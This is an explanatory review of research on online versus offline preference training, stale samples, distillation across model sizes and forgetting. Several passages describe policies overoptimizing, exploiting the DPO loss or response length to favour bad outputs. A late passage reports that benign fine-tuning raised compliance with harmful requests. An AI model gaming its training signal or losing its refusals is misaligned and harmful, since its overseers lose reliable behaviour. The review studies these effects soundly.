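Both used a loss called IPO, a relative of DPO. With $h$ as defined for DPO, it is

$$\Big(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

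DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$ widens, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap. That gap is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in the online runs. At a gap of 5, the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's is about 150 times what it was under the starting policy.

Tang and colleagues used the gold model to compare each policy's responses with those of a reference policy trained online against the gold model. At 770 million parameters, online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Both kinds of training eventually led to overoptimization. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain why offline training did worse, because the researchers tried several learning rates, penalties and run lengths for offline training but only one combination for online training.

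### Replaying the online run in random order

Offline training could do worse than online training because the dataset lacks useful responses, or because its responses don't match the policy as it changes. To separate these causes, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on the saved pairs.

Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences, because the starting weights, data and loss are the same. Tang and colleagues then shuffled the pairs. This keeps the coverage of the online data, since every prompt, response and label is still there, but the responses no longer come from the current policy. Early in training, the policy may learn from responses that a nearly finished version wrote, and late in training from responses that the starting version wrote. In a run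 of 4,000 updates, shuffling moves a pair by about 1,300 updates on average.

At 770 million parameters, the shuffled data worked little better than the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to online training. So on the other tasks, the policy needed the right responses at the right time. The timing didn't have to be exact, since light shuffling did no harm and performance fell only when the shuffling became extensive. Noukhovitch and colleagues similarly found that a lag of one update hardly hurts performance.

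The result also depends on the loss. With best-of-2 fine-tuning, which imitates the better response in each pair, training on shuffled data matched online training. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that this method performed poorly on stale samples. The two results may be compatible, because Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, which hides differences in learning speed.

In another test, both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, so their quality was high, but offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting policy. Datasets in which the starting policy had written at least one of the two responses worked better, which again suggests that the match between the data and the starting policy matters.

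### What changed at 3 and 11 billion parameters

Tang and colleagues then trained the larger policies online, offline and on shuffled online data, keeping the proxy at 770 million parameters. For each method and size, they took the 90th percentile of the win rates across all runs and divided it by the online figure for that size, so online training always scores 1.

On two of the three tasks reported, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed clearly as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The third task, Chatbot Arena, showed no clear trend. The gap between online training and training on ordinary offline data also narrowed, but much more slowly, and it might level off before it closes.

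The abstract sounds more negative, stating that the discrepancy "appears not to be addressed by simply scaling up policy networks". The hypothesis was that scale alone would close the gap, so that developers of large models could do without fresh samples. A gap that narrows slowly and may level off is evidence against that hypothesis, but the shuffled data still suggests that size has a substantial effect.

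The two trends also imply something about the data. The gap between online and offline training is the sum of a loss from the order of the data (online minus shuffled) and a loss from its content (shuffled minus offline). These invented scores follow the same pattern as the results:

| | Small policy | Large policy |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shuffled online data | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary offline data | 0.65 | 0.75 |
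| Loss from order | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Loss from content | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The loss from order falls by 0.25, but the whole gap falls by only 0.10 because the loss from content has grown. Content therefore accounts for more of the remaining gap. Tang and colleagues likewise concluded that coverage explains more of the difference in larger policies. This limits the practical benefit of the extra tolerance, since a developer must do the online run first to obtain the shuffled dataset.

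### The larger policies had less training

To save computing power, Tang and colleagues cut the batch size from 32 pairs at 770 million parameters to 16 at 3 billion and 8 at 11 billion. They also trained the larger policies for fewer steps. The largest policy therefore saw less than a quarter as many pairs as the smallest did in a run with the standard settings.

Shorter runs could make larger policies look more tolerant than they are. With half as many updates, shuffling moves each pair half as far on average, and a policy that has changed less is also closer to everything in the dataset. The supervised stage also differed by size, with the smallest policy making three to four passes over the data, the middle one about one, and the largest half a pass.

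Dividing by the online score gives the percentage lost, which makes the loss look smaller for models that start from a higher level. If the larger policies had higher win rates before preference training, part of the narrowing may come from using this measure.

The small proxy preference model may also have held back online training at the larger policy sizes. Tang and colleagues expect that a larger proxy would raise the peak performance of online training and widen the gap again. If a developer scaled up the policy and the proxy together, the gap might therefore narrow less than it did in these experiments.

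### Larger models overoptimize less on fixed pairs

A month later, a second study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), varied policy size in purely offline training. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops widening the gap between two responses once it reaches a set margin. For each method and size they tried seven values of $\beta$. A low $\beta$ lets the policy move far from its starting point, which they call a wide KL budget. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

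Under all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With the same values of $\beta$, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger models, reached lower win rates and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none. But with wide KL budgets, most of its runs still did best after about a quarter of the data, or roughly 180 updates, and then declined.

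The curves fit a formula from earlier work on reward models. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, quality follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that can vary with model size. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, so a model with a higher ratio of $a$ to $b$ can move further before more training makes it worse.

DPO can overoptimize even without a separate reward model to exploit, because its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses in a pair. Suppose the starting policy considers responses A and B equally likely, people prefer each of them half the time, and response C never appears in the dataset. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 1%, 1% and 98%. Nothing in the data prevents the policy from writing C almost every time, however bad C is.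 In online training, the policy would soon generate C and the proxy would judge it.

Tang and colleagues saw signs of this in their 770-million-parameter policies. During training, even the better responses in the offline dataset became less likely, and their likelihood fell most in the offline runs. The online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies, even though they were no better than chance at telling which response in a pair was better, while the offline policies were right 60% to 70% of the time.

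Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ length alone could explain in responses from each trained model. The share was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. It was also higher at every size when the KL budget was small. The smallest model's larger KL divergence therefore does not explain its heavier reliance on length, since a larger divergence would have lowered the share. Penalizing length did not prevent overoptimization in the 2.8-billion-parameter model and may have made it worse.

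All sizes had the same learning rate and batch size, which makes this a cleaner size comparison than the T5X one. With 256 test prompts, sampling error on each win rate is about 3 points, too small to explain a pattern that recurs across three losses and seven budgets. But the study has no online runs, so it can't show how much of the small model's trouble came from offline data. Small models may overoptimize more easily whatever the source of the data. Two of the 1-billion-parameter PPO runs by Huang and colleagues overoptimized even on nearly fresh samples.

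The two studies also differ on when decline begins. Tang and colleagues found that their policies with 770 million and 3 billion parameters peaked at a similar KL divergence, although they caution that each divergence is measured from a different starting policy.

### A gap that opened with size

A more recent size comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), suggests the opposite. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics problems, using the same software and learning rate for every method. The offline methods learned from fixed pairs that the models had generated themselves, supervised fine-tuning used reference solutions, and the online method was a version of GRPO.

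| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% |
| Online GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% |

At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO gained slightly more than online training. At 1.5 billion, it achieved only 67% of the online gain and finished 8.9 points behind. Li suggests that the larger model solved enough problems to learn from its own correct answers. If so, the gap widened because online training became more effective, not because the larger model was worse at learning from offline data. DPO also gained more at the larger size.

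This compares whole methods, since GRPO and DPO differ in their losses as well as their data. It also covers only two small sizes. Li didn't run online training at 3 or 7 billion parameters, where its advantage might have shrunk or grown. The advantage was also specific to the training task. On harder competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with five methods, including online GRPO and DPO, scored within 0.54 points of one another. Much of the difference on the easier problems may reflect how reliably each model gave its answer in the required format.

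At 8 billion parameters, offline training can still fall far behind online training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the sampler's weights. They never updated them in the offline runs, so all the responses came from the starting model. The second column shows results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model.

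| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Share of the online gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 46% |
| New weights every 10 updates | 81.6% | 97% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 100% |

On competition mathematics, offline DPO raised the score from 47.4% to 53.7%. Sending new weights to the model that generates responses every 100 updates, so that it lagged by about 50 updates on average, raised the score to 58.9%, as high as fully online training. Like the T5X results with light shuffling, this suggests that having reasonably recent data matters more than having perfectly fresh data. Every run used the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the results don't show whether the gap changes with size.

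More preference data doesn't seem to close the gap either. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), online DPO's win rate stayed roughly 10 to 12 points above offline DPO's as the dataset grew. The experiment varied the amount of data but not the size of the policy.

### Mixing the policy's own responses with other pairs

Developers can also mix the two kinds of data. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) used DPO to train two policies based on Llama 3.1 8B on pairs from a public dataset, pairs sampled from the policy before training, or half of each. They call the sampled pairs on-policy, although these become stale as soon as training starts. Each run used the same total number of pairs, and the scores are again AlpacaEval win rates.

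| Policy | Before DPO | Public pairs | Own pairs | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |

The two pure datasets nearly tied overall, but each did better on different tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the policy's own pairs worked better for mathematics and coding, by 5.7 and 7.0 points, while the public pairs worked better for creative writing and personal recommendations, by about 3 points each. Comparing model sizes on only one type of task could therefore mislead about the others. Greater variety alone doesn't explain why the mixture did best. When Li and Khashabi made the policy's own responses more varied by sampling more randomly, the responses got worse and so did the results.

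The benefit of mixing also depends on the quality of the offline pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) started from the same Tulu model and made 10% of the data on-policy. This raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were high-quality, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further improvement. In the paper's other experiments, improving the preferred response in each pair helped far more than changing the rejected one.

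That emphasis on quality contrasts with the T5X experiments, where excellent responses from the final online policy barely helped a 770-million-parameter model. Larger policies may be better at using good responses that they wouldn't have generated. But the studies differ in model family, loss and data as well as size, and neither tests this idea. Both mixing studies used only 8-billion-parameter policies.

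A policy's earlier tuning can matter as much as the source of the preference pairs. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that pairs from a much stronger model worked better than the policy's own for Mistral-Base, but worse for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which were already instruction-tuned. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) similarly concludes that varied data helps most early in preference training and high-quality data helps most later. A fair comparison across sizes would need policies at the same stage of tuning, but the largest T5X policy had far less supervised training than the smallest.

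### Correcting for the policy's drift

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) keep the offline pairs but change how much each one counts. They start from the observation that the DPO and IPO losses contain a term that acts like a KL penalty only if the pairs come from the current policy. With offline pairs, the term behaves much like a KL penalty near the start of training, but less so as the policy moves away from its starting point. It can then push probability towards responses outside the dataset, which is the opposite of what a penalty should do.

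Their correction multiplies the loss on each pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

and caps the weight to keep a few pairs from dominating. If both responses have become half as likely as they were at the start, the pair counts for a quarter as much. In a small example with four possible responses, the uncorrected term and a true KL penalty pulled in nearly the same direction when $\beta$ was high. At low values of $\beta$ they diverged and sometimes pulled in opposite directions, whereas the corrected term stayed close to the true penalty throughout.

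The weights are exact only if the starting policy generated the pairs. Many public datasets contain responses from various other models, and for those the denominators would have to be each response's probability under the model that generated it.

The analysis by Nguyen and colleagues also suggests why small models might have more trouble with offline pairs. In the Pythia experiments, the 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point at the same $\beta$, so the built-in penalty should have stopped working soonest for that model. If that is the cause, this correction should help small policies more than large ones.

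## Do larger models learn better from text written by other models?

In distillation, a student model learns from text written by a teacher model. A larger student might gain more from useful text or lose less from harmful text. People often treat these separate claims as one. Testing either claim requires the student's score before training.

### The learnability gap

The best-known size comparison doesn't report that score. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (February 2025) fine-tuned ten students with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on solutions to competition mathematics problems. One set had long reasoning traces, in which the teacher tries several approaches and checks its work, and the other had short traces. Both teachers had 32 billion parameters, so they differed in style, not size. A second comparison used teachers with 72 billion and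 3 billion parameters. In each comparison, the researchers kept only problems that both teachers had solved.

The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks. The differences come from unrounded scores.

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Difference | 72B teacher | 3B teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | 16.9 | 20.4 | −3.5 |
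| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | 32.2 | 33.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | 39.7 | 39.4 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | 48.9 | 42.3 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | 52.9 | 49.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | 59.5 | 53.0 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | 16.5 | 18.5 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | 32.8 | 31.2 | +1.6 |
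| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | 25.6 | 25.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | 57.6 | 53.3 | +4.3 |

In both families, every student with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and every larger student did better with long ones. Li and colleagues call this the "small model learnability gap". In the Llama family, the advantage of long traces was about the same at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

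The small students' results are based on large benchmarks. The 1.5-billion-parameter student, for example, scored 10.7 points lower with long traces on a test of 5,000 problems. The largest gain, Qwen2.5-32B's 13.7 points with long traces, is less certain because 10.5 of those points come from two competitions with only 70 problems between them. But the model also scored 13.2 points higher with long traces on a harder set of 675 problems, so the gain is unlikely to be pure chance.

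The teacher comparison is harder to interpret. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, the smaller teacher was its own starting version, and it learned as well from its own solutions as from those of the 72-billion-parameter model. The larger Qwen students were stronger than the smaller teacher, so the stronger teacher's advantage may partly reflect harm from the weaker one's text. The pattern was also much weaker with Gemma teachers of 9 and 27 billion parameters, where the difference was −0.6 points for the smallest Qwen student and +1.8 for the largest.

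### Did the students improve at all?

The learnability gap compares two kinds of text written by other models, so it doesn't measure whether either kind improved the student. Suppose a student scores 14.8 after training on long traces and 19.5 after training on short ones. The short traces helped if it scored 17 before training, but both kinds hurt if it scored 25.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the experiments on the Qwen students with the same data and settings, and added the missing scores from before distillation. In most cases, distillation made the student worse. The capacity gap was therefore often a difference in how much each teacher lowered the student's score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview published in October, still presents the gap as a case of small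 students learning more from a weaker teacher's shorter reasoning.

The rerun also casts doubt on the remedy of mixing training data. Li and colleagues had mixed one part long traces with four parts short ones, which raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score to 45.9. A similar mixture of solutions from the large and small teachers gave 45.8. But the mixtures used much larger batches, so the students received only a tenth as many updates. When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student with the same batch size for both kinds of data, the large teacher's solutions alone worked at least as well as the mixture of teachers. At least part of the mixtures' benefit seems to have come from changing the student less.

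This also matters for the size comparison, because Li and colleagues updated every weight in the smaller students but trained the largest with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA may have limited the damage to the large students, although its learning rate was ten times higher. They didn't compare the two methods on students of the same size.

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) test the effect of size more cleanly. They measured nine students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters before training, then trained every weight in each using the same settings. The long traces came from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and the training sets ranged from 8,000 to 220,000 examples.

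After 8,000 examples, accuracy had fallen for every model family and size. Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 50% to 45%, while Gemma-3-1B dropped from 24% to about 6%. The larger students recovered sooner. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its starting score after 16,000 examples and reached 66% after 32,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 to slightly exceed its starting score. After 220,000 examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B was still at 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B was at 15%, down from 24%.

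These results support both claims, at least for long mathematical traces. They also help explain the disagreement over the learnability gap. Li and colleagues' long-trace dataset had 5,383 examples, fewer than the smallest set in this study, so many of their student models may have stopped training before they could recover.

Luo and colleagues suggest that student models pick up the style of long reasoning before they learn to reason well. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of Qwen responses containing some form of self-checking rose from under 5% to about 75%. On simple arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B's responses grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens and its accuracy fell by 30%. More steps give a student more chances to make mistakes, and checking helps only if the student can recognize them.

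Training on another model's solutions can harm small students even when the solutions are short. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), Kim, Jung and colleagues trained three students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on solutions from teachers whose style they could vary from long to short. The students finished below their starting scores in 41 of 54 settings, including six of the nine with the shortest style. The experiment had no larger students, but *MiCoTA* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter student improved on its original score when it learned from strong reasoning models. *MiCoTA* then used that student to write shorter traces for smaller ones.

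### When larger students lose more

On other tasks, one of the two claims can hold without the other. Kajitsuka and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 students on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems. The table shows accuracy on two of these tasks, with about 100 test questions each and one run per setting.

| Student | Arithmetic, before | Arithmetic, 72B teacher | Arithmetic, long traces | Counting, before | Counting, 72B teacher | Counting, long traces |
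|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 27 | 89 | 83 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| 1.5B | 67 | 65 | 93 | 56 | 53 | 44 |
| 3B | 90 | 89 | 98 | 62 | 45 | 48 |
| 7B | 95 | 88 | 82 | 82 | 56 | 40 |

On arithmetic, the smallest student gained more than 50 points from either kind of text, while the largest got worse. On counting, every student lost accuracy, and the largest lost the most. With long traces, the largest student's score fell by 42 points and the smallest's by 22. These losses were similar as percentages of their starting scores (51% and 46%), but with the 72-billion-parameter teacher, the largest student lost a larger percentage too.

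The starting scores explain much of this. A student that starts at 95% can gain at most five points but can lose far more. On counting, training also pulled students with very different starting scores towards roughly the same level, so the best student lost the most. Larger students usually start higher, so on easy tasks they can look less tolerant of text written by other models.

Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 other tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. Distillation usually helped on these tasks, and the choice of teacher mattered little on average. Across four student sizes, the students scored 67.5% with a 14-billion-parameter teacher and 68.0% with a 72-billion-parameter one. But the learnability gap remained on eight of the 11 tasks where distillation reliably helped. On those eight, the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students, and its advantage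 shrank or reversed as students grew. Short traces showed the same pattern relative to long ones on only two of ten tasks.

A strong teacher also solves more problems, so it supplies more training examples. On a task about matching brackets, the 72-billion-parameter teacher supplied 90 correct solutions and the smaller teacher 49. The average difference between their students was 18.5 points, but it fell to 3.25 when both groups trained only on problems that both teachers had solved. Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the text by filtering their data this way, but they also removed one of the main reasons to choose a strong teacher.

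### Size or prior knowledge?

An exception in Li and colleagues' results suggests that parameter count isn't the decisive factor. They compared two students of the same size, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a math-specialized version. The math model lost much less from long traces and gained more from the large teacher. Li and colleagues suspect that small models do poorly on such data because they have too little knowledge of the subject. Larger models usually have more, so comparing general models of different sizes can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of parameter count.

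One pair of models can't settle the question. The specialist might cope better because it understands the solutions, or because its earlier training contained similar text, which made the solutions less off-policy for it. Measuring how probable each student finds the teacher's solutions before training would help distinguish these explanations. Li and colleagues also found larger gaps in models that had only been pretrained than in instruction-tuned ones, which again shows that models of equal size can respond differently.

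*CoT-Valve* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 52.7% after training on a strong model's long reasoning traces, and 55.5% with a method that produced shorter ones. Larger models did not show this benefit from moderately short reasoning. The benefit also disappeared on more complex datasets, where models needed the extra steps.

### Better answers or more familiar ones?

Preference training involves the same trade-off, since another model's answers may be better than the policy's own but less like what the policy would write. *InCo-DPO* measures both sides of it. A reward model scores the quality of each answer, and familiarity is calculated from the policy's token probabilities as

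$$w = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\sum_v \pi(v)^2}\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The denominator is the average probability of a token that the policy samples itself. If the policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the denominator is 0.38. Choosing the first token contributes a factor of 1.3 and choosing the last a factor of 0.5. The policy's own answers usually score above 0.9, and other models' answers below 0.6.

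For each prompt, the researchers sampled five answers from the policy and five from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and made a preference pair from the best and worst in each set. The larger model's answers had much higher rewards, but they worked better than the policy's own only for Mistral-Base, which had been lightly fine-tuned despite its name, and not for the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models. All three policies have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. A heavily tuned model has less to gain from good answers, and training on another model's text can disrupt the style it has already developed.

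InCo-DPO has the larger model write only the first two, four or eight tokens of an answer and lets the policy finish it. This raises the reward noticeably while keeping most of the text familiar to the policy. Gemma-2-9B-it trained this way reached a 60.8% win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, and did better than when trained on either model's answers alone.

In *CROCO*, a study of European languages, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested the reverse case, in which a larger model learns from a smaller one. They trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on its own responses and, separately, on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model. It gained up to 3.6 points in a language from its own responses, but at most 1.7 from the smaller model's. They concluded that the source of the responses matters more than their quality.

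The evidence for that conclusion is thin. When the 9-billion-parameter model trained on all seven languages at once, its average gain was only 0.4 points with its own responses and 0.2 with the smaller model's. The smaller model was also weaker and from a different family, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mismatch from that of response quality. Training the small model on the large one's responses would have helped separate them.

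The training method made a much bigger difference. When EuroLLM-9B was trained to imitate the highest-scoring responses in all seven languages, its average score hardly changed if the responses were its own but fell by 6.8 points if they came from the smaller model. DPO trains on the difference between two responses, so it does less to make the policy copy features that both share. How well a larger policy seems to tolerate another model's text can therefore depend on the training method.

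### Letting the student write

On-policy distillation avoids most of the mismatch by having the student write the text. It works as follows:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates how probable it would have found each token at that point.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In ordinary distillation, the student trains only on the teacher's text, so it never learns how to continue after its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, it gets feedback on text it generated itself. This feedback comes at every token, whereas reinforcement learning with checkable rewards gives feedback once per answer.

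The loss is usually a KL divergence in one of two directions. If $p$ is the student's distribution over the next token $a$ and $q$ is the teacher's, they are

$$\text{forward: } \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Forward KL gives most weight to tokens that are likely under the teacher, and reverse KL to tokens that are likely under the student. With reverse KL, $\log(q/p)$ acts as the advantage of a token, where $q$ is the teacher's probability for the token and $p$ is the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.4 and training makes the token less likely.

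If small students learn worse from other models' text because it differs from what they would write themselves, they should benefit most from on-policy distillation, which trains them on their own answers. But a very weak student may write too few useful answers for the teacher's feedback to help much. Testing this would require comparing ordinary and on-policy distillation from the same teacher at several student sizes.

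### How stale can the student's answers become?

As in reinforcement learning, running generation and training in parallel saves time but makes the student's answers stale. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncOPD*, tested the effect of this staleness on Qwen3-4B-Base, using a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model as the teacher. They varied the lag from 0 to 128 batches, with four updates per batch, so the largest lag was 512 updates. At that lag, the student's initial version wrote the answers for 128 of the 200 batches.

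Reverse KL did better with fresh answers but lost accuracy faster as the lag grew, and eventually fell behind forward KL. Kang and colleagues trace this to the system keeping only a few of the teacher's scores at each position, because storing one for every token in the vocabulary would be impractical. Suppose the old student's most likely tokens were A and B, and the teacher scored only those. If the current student's most likely token is C, reverse KL needs a score that doesn't exist. Forward KL depends on the tokens the teacher rates most likely, which don't change as the student learns.

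The best remedy for reverse KL was to recalculate the advantage with the current student's probabilities and weight it by the unclipped importance ratio. M2PO, which had worked well on stale samples in reinforcement learning, was no better. Scoring several possible next tokens at each position also helped. This takes little compute in distillation, because the teacher can score a token without a completed answer. With 16 tokens per position, the fitted drop in score between no lag and a lag of 128 batches was about 2 to 5 points, depending on the benchmark. None of these corrections changes the earlier text, which the current student might no longer write.

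Kang and colleagues tested the full range of lags only on the 4-billion-parameter student. They also compared parallel and synchronous training at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, but with a queue only a few batches deep. Averaged over four settings at each size, parallel training changed the score by −0.5, 0.0 and +0.4 points. This is weak evidence of a small advantage for larger students, because the scores come from just 30 competition problems and individual settings varied by up to 2 points in either direction. With a fixed lag of two updates, the average changes were −1.3, +0.7 and +0.2, so the smallest student again did worst, but the 4-billion-parameter student did best.

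A related experiment shows no steady trend either. In *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) used the starting version of each student as its teacher and gave the teacher the correct solution. Parallel training without correction lowered average accuracy by 0.5 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.3 at 4 billion and 0.6 at 8 billion. The 4-billion-parameter student also had the stalest answers, with an average lag of 6.7 updates compared with 5.4 and 5.0 for the others, but that difference is too small to explain a loss more than twice as large as the others'.

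Wu and colleagues then discarded answers more than six updates old and gave less weight to tokens where the teacher was uncertain. All three students scored slightly higher than they had in the synchronous runs. Those runs didn't use the new token weights, so the improvement may have come from a better loss rather than from greater tolerance of stale text. Neither study includes ordinary distillation, so we can't tell whether the benefit of training on the student's own text grows or shrinks with the student's size.

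## Does size protect existing abilities and safety behaviour?

Most of the size comparisons so far scored models only on the task they were learning. A training run can reach its target score on that task and still damage abilities that nobody measured. For example, in *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters on legal data. Its scores for general knowledge and instruction following rose by 0.4% and 0.7%, but its score on multilingual tests fell by 16.4%.

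Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety behaviour. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 138 short fine-tuning runs on such data. In 84 of them, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. A large model trained on stale samples may therefore become less safe even if it keeps its mathematics score.

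### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cause forgetting, the loss of existing abilities during new training. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For mathematics and chemistry, the supervised runs used answers from two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO on the model's own answers, with no KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and kept those with the best combinations of new and old skills. Six benchmarks measured the old skills, including general knowledge, truthfulness and coding.

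At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them. The best predictor of the damage was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the new task, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one. Unlike the usual RLHF penalty, this measure averages over the starting model's responses. A curve based on it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-classification experiment, which was cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times, it accounted for 96%. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%.

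Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy data helps because it keeps the policy close to its starting point. Training a policy on its own answers can only make it favour answers it already gives, while training on text from other sources can change it much more. In the image experiment, they also calculated which correct labels would require the smallest KL shift, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Off-policy data may therefore do little damage if it is close enough to what the model would have produced.

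To test the effect of size, Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the supervised chemistry runs with Qwen 2.5 models of 3 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off was the same at all three sizes, and reaching high accuracy in chemistry meant a substantial loss on the old benchmarks. The sweep covers one task and one model family, and the results are presented as curves, without a table of the losses. It has no reinforcement learning runs at 7 or 14 billion parameters, so we can't tell from it whether the advantage of on-policy data changes with size. None of their experiments tested stale samples.

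### Do larger models forget less?

Shenfeld and colleagues cite three earlier studies to support the view that larger models forget less, but at least one of them, by Yun Luo and colleagues, may have found the opposite. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) lists that study as showing that forgetting gets worse with scale, with a drop of about 10% on a test of general knowledge.

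Harmon and colleagues' own results slightly favour larger models. They compared almost 30 models before and after various kinds of post-training, and counted the questions that each model answered correctly before and wrongly afterwards. An average score can miss these losses, because it stays the same if a model forgets ten answers and learns ten others. They also subtracted the changes expected from lucky guesses. Larger models forgot slightly less after further pretraining on code or mathematics and after instruction tuning. This result is more convincing because larger models usually know more and so have more to forget. However, these were published models, and their developers may have used different data or settings at each size.

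*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also reports that larger models forgot less. After training on some language pairs, Qwen2.5-7B lost much less of its ability to translate other pairs than Qwen2.5-0.5B did.

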